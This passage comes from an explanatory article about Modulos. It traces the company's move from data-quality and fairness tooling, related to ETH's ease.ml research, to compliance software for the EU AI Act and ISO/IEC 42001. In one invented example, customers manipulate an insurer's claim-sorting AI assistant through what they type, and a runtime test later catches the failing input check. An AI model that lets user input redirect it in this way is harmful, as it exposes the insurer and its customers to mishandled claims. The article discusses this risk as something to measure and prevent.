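The user also has to decide what fairness means. Version 1.1.1 added two more goals, statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates, and predictive parity, which requires approved applicants to repay at equal rates. The goals usually conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women would repay, and a model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, regardless of sex. The model satisfies equalized odds exactly, but it approves 76 men and 62 women, and 95% of the approved men repay, compared with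 87% of the approved women. A record that looks harmless under one goal may therefore rank among the worst under another.

Version 1.1.2 gave users better tools for such decisions. Bruderer describes how users could select part of the ranking and compare its feature values with the rest, which could help them tell a batch of data-entry errors from a real difference between groups. Users could also edit labels on the platform and retrain automatically, which made it easier to fix wrong labels but also to change correct ones because they lowered the score.

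### What the platform shared with ease.ml

The product and the research prototypes overlap most in ranking data and searching for models.

| ease.ml component | Closest feature in the Modulos release notes | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| DataMagic (ingestion) | Data checks, statistics and automatic gap-filling | DataMagic also converts documents and generates extra examples |
| Snoopy (feasibility study) | None | Modulos users found the limit when scores stopped rising |
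| CPClean (missing values) | Automatic gap-filling | CPClean ranks the records that a person should complete |
| Market (new labels) | Missing-label detection | Modulos did not publish its method |
| DataScope (ranking examples) | Shapley values | Modulos also offered influence functions |
| AutoML | AutoML | ease.ml searches again when a new type of model appears |
| ci (statistical release test) | None | Modulos showed scores without a required test-set size |
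| ModelPicker (choosing a current model) | None | Modulos users chose by score, speed or size |

Modulos also ordered the steps differently, starting with the model search, whereas ease.ml checks feasibility first. Searching first helps because it gives the user a working model and influence functions need a trained one. But a user whose labels are hopelessly noisy has to run the search before finding out. Even then, if the score plateaus, the user can't tell whether the data have reached their limit or the ranking has stopped finding the errors.

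The missing release test matters more with each round of the loop, because each round can reuse the same validation data. Schawinski and Zhang had worked on a solution to this problem with Renggli and colleagues three years earlier.

None of this establishes that Modulos used ease.ml's code. The Shapley methods were public, and *data_valuation*, part of the software library of another company, Cleanlab, also computes nearest-neighbour Shapley values. Bruderer's release notes mention neither ease.ml nor DataScope. Aguilar and colleagues describe learning from Modulos's industrial partners, but that experience passed from the company to the lab. Modulos's team page, *Our Vision*, describes Zhang's research without connecting it to a product feature.

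By contrast, the Swiss Data Science Center stated that its own ease.ml project, which began in January 2019, aimed to integrate the software into the centre's Renku platform. The shared people, methods and timing make it likely that the research influenced Modulos, but it is unknown whether Modulos reused any of the code.

### Data quality as a legal duty

Modulos was already selling data quality as a way to meet regulation. In its profile for the March 2022 AMLD conference, the company promised help with the "ethical and social responsibility requirements of international regulatory bodies". In its launch release in May, it described high-quality, complete and fair training data as a key requirement of the EU AI Act, then still a proposal, and offered the platform as a way to build AI "in line with the coming regulatory requirements". Maran told lenders that the proposal classed credit scoring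 as high-risk and that fines could reach 6% of global turnover or €30 million.

This gave customers a reason to clean their data even if their models were already accurate enough. It also made the choice between correcting and removing records matter more, because a bank that deletes accurate records to improve a fairness score makes its data less complete.

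## The move to AI governance and how the compliance platform works

By November 2023, Modulos was selling compliance as a standalone product. Modulos (2023) announced a risk management system for its Responsible AI Platform, meant to connect data scientists with risk and compliance staff. The company still used that name in May 2024, but by July it was calling the product the AI Governance Platform.

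In *What the EU AI Act Really Means with Kevin Schawinski*, an autumn 2024 interview with the AI monitoring company Fiddler, Schawinski said the Act prompted the move to AI governance. He said Modulos had read an early draft about three years before and seen "a fantastic opportunity to build a product" for a time when the law would regulate AI. That timing fits the European Commission's publication of its proposal in April 2021. But Modulos's next product was the data-centric platform of 2022, for which the company used the law mainly as another reason to clean data. Its startup.ch profile, from the same stage, says the "data-centric approach" will help companies comply with new European rules. Reading the draft may have started the change, but a product built around compliance took about two more years.

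Schawinski also told Fiddler that he had left academia to work on responsible and trustworthy AI and to help people build better models. In an early post, the founders' stated reason was simply that AI was too hard to use.

### What the Act requires

The Act regulates products that contain AI, whatever the technology inside them. Its duties depend on how the AI is used. Schawinski gave the example of a model that decides who gets credit, which is much riskier than the same model used to filter spam. The Act bans a few uses and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, including recruitment, education and credit scoring. The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which Schawinski compared to an audit, before selling it in the EU.

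Two of the high-risk duties are especially relevant to Modulos's products. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. This requirement was the best legal argument for the 2022 platform. Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that its actions can be traced later. Cleaning the data does not help meet that duty. A tool for ranking training examples also could not cover most of the other high-risk duties, such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, so a company that wanted to sell compliance with the whole Act needed a different product.

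### The deadline moves

In July 2025, Modulos (2025) announced that it had raised CHF 8.7 million from existing investors. It cited "imminent compliance deadlines", above all August 2026, when most high-risk duties were due to begin. Four months later, the Commission proposed postponing them, as reported in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The amendment became law in July 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

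Modulos responded by telling customers not to wait. On the day of the political agreement, its *EU AI Act Delayed* (2026) called the postponement "almost certainly the only delay you will get". In July, its *EU AI Act Omnibus Published* (2026) repeated the claim without "almost". It argued that the Commission's proposal had tied the start of the duties to the readiness of technical standards, but the final law sets fixed dates that only a new law can change.

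That argument is weaker than it looks, because August 2026 was also a fixed date and the EU changed it with a new law in about eight months. A better reason to expect no second delay is that missing standards were the main excuse for the first, and those standards have begun to arrive. Modulos also has an interest in customers starting early.

The amendment may also reduce demand because, as Modulos explains, high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A bank that launches a credit model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could avoid the high-risk duties for years.

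However, the company has a second source of demand. Schawinski told Fiddler that several large technology companies, which he did not name, had ordered their suppliers to get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, or lose them as customers. The technology companies can set their own deadlines for certification.

### From a requirement to a record

The platform turns a legal text into a list of tasks and keeps a dated record of who did them. Modulos' *AI governance that runs on a schedule*, together with the company's guide to the standard, *ISO/IEC 42001 certification for your AI management system*, describes roughly these steps:

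1. The customer registers each AI system with an owner. The software also looks for systems that nobody registered, such as assistants that employees have built for themselves.
2. The customer chooses a framework, which is a law or standard, and receives its requirements. For the AI Act, these depend on the system's risk class and on whether the customer built the system or only uses it.
3. The platform links each requirement to controls, the measures that meet it.
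4. Staff carry out the controls and attach evidence, meaning records that prove a measure is in place. The software can collect these from tools such as GitHub, Google Drive and Jira.
5. An AI agent estimates what each risk could cost per year.
6. Scheduled tests compare measurements from the running system with limits.
7. Another agent reviews the controls and proposes a readiness score, but a person decides whether to mark a control as done.

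Most of the promised saving comes from the third step, because one control can serve several frameworks. The library has 929 controls for 26 frameworks. By Modulos's count, 89 of the 104 controls for ISO/IEC 42001 also serve another framework, and 60 of them serve ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used information security standard. The idea predates the current product. In an undated brochure for the Responsible AI Platform, Modulos had already promised to reuse controls across the AI Act and the frameworks of Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

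Logging is one example of such an overlap. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events, and a control in ISO/IEC 42001 calls for an organisation to decide when its systems should keep event logs, at minimum while they are in use. Suppose a bank's engineers set up its credit model to record the time of each decision, the model version, the input and the name of any employee who overrode the result. They attach the logging settings and a sample of the log to one control, and that evidence counts towards both frameworks.

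The overlap is only partial. An auditor checking the ISO standard may be satisfied with a sound logging policy and a few systems that follow it. Article 12 applies to each high-risk system separately, so a second credit model that keeps no logs violates it however good the policy is. Modulos warns customers that confusing organisation-wide controls with those for a single system delays certification. Its slogan that one control "implemented once counts everywhere it applies" is therefore more accurate for policies than for engineering work on individual systems.

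### Putting a price on risk

Modulos illustrates the later steps with an invented insurer whose AI assistant sorts claims. One risk is that customers manipulate the assistant through what they type. In June the platform values this risk at €63,000 a year, below the insurer's limit of €75,000. In August the insurer opens a second channel for customers, and the value rises to €90,000. Two weeks later a test finds that the new channel doesn't check inputs properly. The platform automatically changes the control's status from "executed" to "not executed" and raises the risk's value to €104,000.

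The platform also lowers a "mitigation factor" from 0.55 to 0.48 after the failed test. The figures fit a simple formula:

remaining risk = yearly loss without controls × (1 − mitigation factor)

With a loss of €200,000, this gives 200,000 × 0.45 = €90,000 before the test and 200,000 × 0.52 = €104,000 after it.

A board can compare an AI risk with the expected profit more easily when the risk has a price than when it has a label such as "medium". But both inputs are estimates by an agent called Fermi, presumably after the physicist known for rough calculations from a few guesses. If the loss without controls were really €100,000, the remaining risk after the failed test would be €52,000, well within the limit. Few companies have enough past incidents to know which figure is closer. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than the amount, and the reopened control is probably the most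 useful result, because the insurer can see from it exactly what to repair.

### What became of data valuation

The platform page doesn't describe any feature like DQM, the 2022 feature that ranked training examples by how much harm they did. Modulos now distinguishes its product from data governance, which it defines as managing the quality, privacy and life cycle of data. It also says that customers' training data "stay where they are".

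The platform's closest remaining function to DQM is a record of fairness scores. In the company's sample code, a customer's own software calculates a score of 0.92 for demographic parity and sends it to the platform. Demographic parity is another name for statistical parity, one of the goals DQM users could choose. DQM would have looked for the training records that lowered the score, whereas the new platform checks whether the score is acceptable, so a customer who has to improve it needs another tool. Such tools are still needed because Article 10 still requires good data. A customer could use DataScope, the ease.ml method for tracing harm back to source records, and attach the results as evidence.

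### What CertX and SGS assessed

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews it uses to govern its AI. Certification applies to the management system, according to both iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), a summary of the rules for auditors, and *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* by DNV, a company that issues the certificates. The certificate doesn't cover products, and Modulos acknowledges that "a certified organization can still ship a weak model".

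A piece of software therefore can't hold this certificate. In July 2024, Modulos (2024) announced that the Swiss auditor CertX had assessed its platform as conforming to the standard, and in the same release called the platform a "certified solution". The company's guide to the standard now describes "product conformity certification" as a separate concept and adds that its certificate was the first under the CertX-AI V1.0 scheme. CertX most likely compared the platform's requirements, controls and functions with the text of the standard and found that they matched. This would reassure a buyer who worries that the platform's lists of requirements and controls are incomplete. It isn't evidence that customers will govern their AI well or that the platform's agents assess controls accurately.

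Calling this "certified" is an overstatement because most readers will think of the better-known certificate for organisations. Modulos adds to the confusion on its platform page by stating that CertX certified "the AI management system behind the platform", which is a claim about how Modulos runs itself. Modulos also names CertX as a customer. If CertX was already a customer in 2024, its assessment was less independent than readers would expect from an "auditor".

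The main customer story is about Xayn, a German company that makes AI for legal work. Modulos' *Fast-tracking ISO 42001 Certification for Xayn* (2025) reports that Xayn was ready for its audit in four weeks, half the time it would have needed without the platform. SGS, a large inspection company, then certified Xayn's management system. The certificate is the strongest part of the story because a separate company issued it. The halved time is an estimate by Xayn's chief executive, who mentioned the work of copying lists of controls out of the standard by hand. No one tested the estimate by also running the project without the platform.

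Xayn also had a head start because, according to Modulos, it already met ISO/IEC 27001 and had a running management system with written policies, assigned roles and a risk register. Modulos now calls the four weeks a "best case" and says six to nine months is typical for organisations with an ISO/IEC 27001 system, or nine to fifteen for those starting from nothing. In its May 2026 post urging readers not to wait, it had put the figure at 12 to 18 months.

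Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't settle compliance with the AI Act either. In 2024 Schawinski called this a political question without an answer, but there is now a partial answer. Since October 2026, a company that follows a different standard, EN 18286, is legally presumed to meet the Act's duty to run a quality management system. Following ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give a company that presumption.

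### Do the records show how a system behaves?

A company can sign every policy and assign every control while its model treats applicants unfairly. Modulos responds to this objection to compliance software with runtime tests, which check measurements from a system in use. In the insurer example, an auditor approved the input check in June, and a runtime test detected its failure in August, months before a yearly audit would have. The platform can also run checks written in ordinary language. One such check detects that three customers learned of a rejected claim before an employee had reviewed it.

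These tests are an improvement on documents alone, but the system's owner has to choose the pass mark. Schawinski told Fiddler that he wished the Act had an appendix of numbers. The Act requires "sufficiently representative" data, for example, and engineers have to work out what that means. He advised choosing a measure and a limit, explaining the choice and continuing to adapt it, because he expected regulators to accept a "good faith effort" while there are few court decisions. He thought clear numerical targets were years away. Until then, a passed test shows that a system meets its owner's standard, which may be low.

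The measurement can also mislead, because the sample fairness score of 0.92 reaches the platform without the number of people used to calculate it. Suppose the score is a ratio of approval rates, and the bank approved 50 of 100 men and 46 of 100 women. With so few applicants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 1.23. A common American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, so the result is consistent with both a fair model and one that falls below this threshold. The research system ease.ml/ci addressed this problem for accuracy, but the platform page describes no equivalent for fairness scores.

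Some of Modulos's partners separately sell work that the platform doesn't do. In the press release *Inspired Assurance partners with Modulos to strengthen executive oversight of AI* (ITWeb, 2026), a South African consultancy offers its sister company's software testing alongside the platform so that clients can show that their AI "works as intended".

### Zhang's role after the change

Schawinski made the public case for the new business. The company quoted him, but not Zhang, in its releases on the risk system, the CertX assessment and the funding round. The views on regulation in this account are therefore Schawinski's or the company's, and Zhang, though a co-founder, may not share them.

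Zhang's main work was elsewhere by then. In May 2024, Modulos still introduced him as a co-founder, board member and ETH professor. By February 2026, it described him as a board member, a professor of data science at the University of Chicago and a co-founder of Together AI, an American company that rents out computing power for training and running AI models. Modulos also said his recent research was on scaling open-source language models. Swiss register data from June 2026 on OnlineInfo.ch list his home as San Francisco.

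Together AI listed him that month as founder and chief technology officer. His profile at the University of Chicago describes his research as "data-centric" and names him as a co-editor-in-chief of DMLR, a journal for data-focused machine-learning research.
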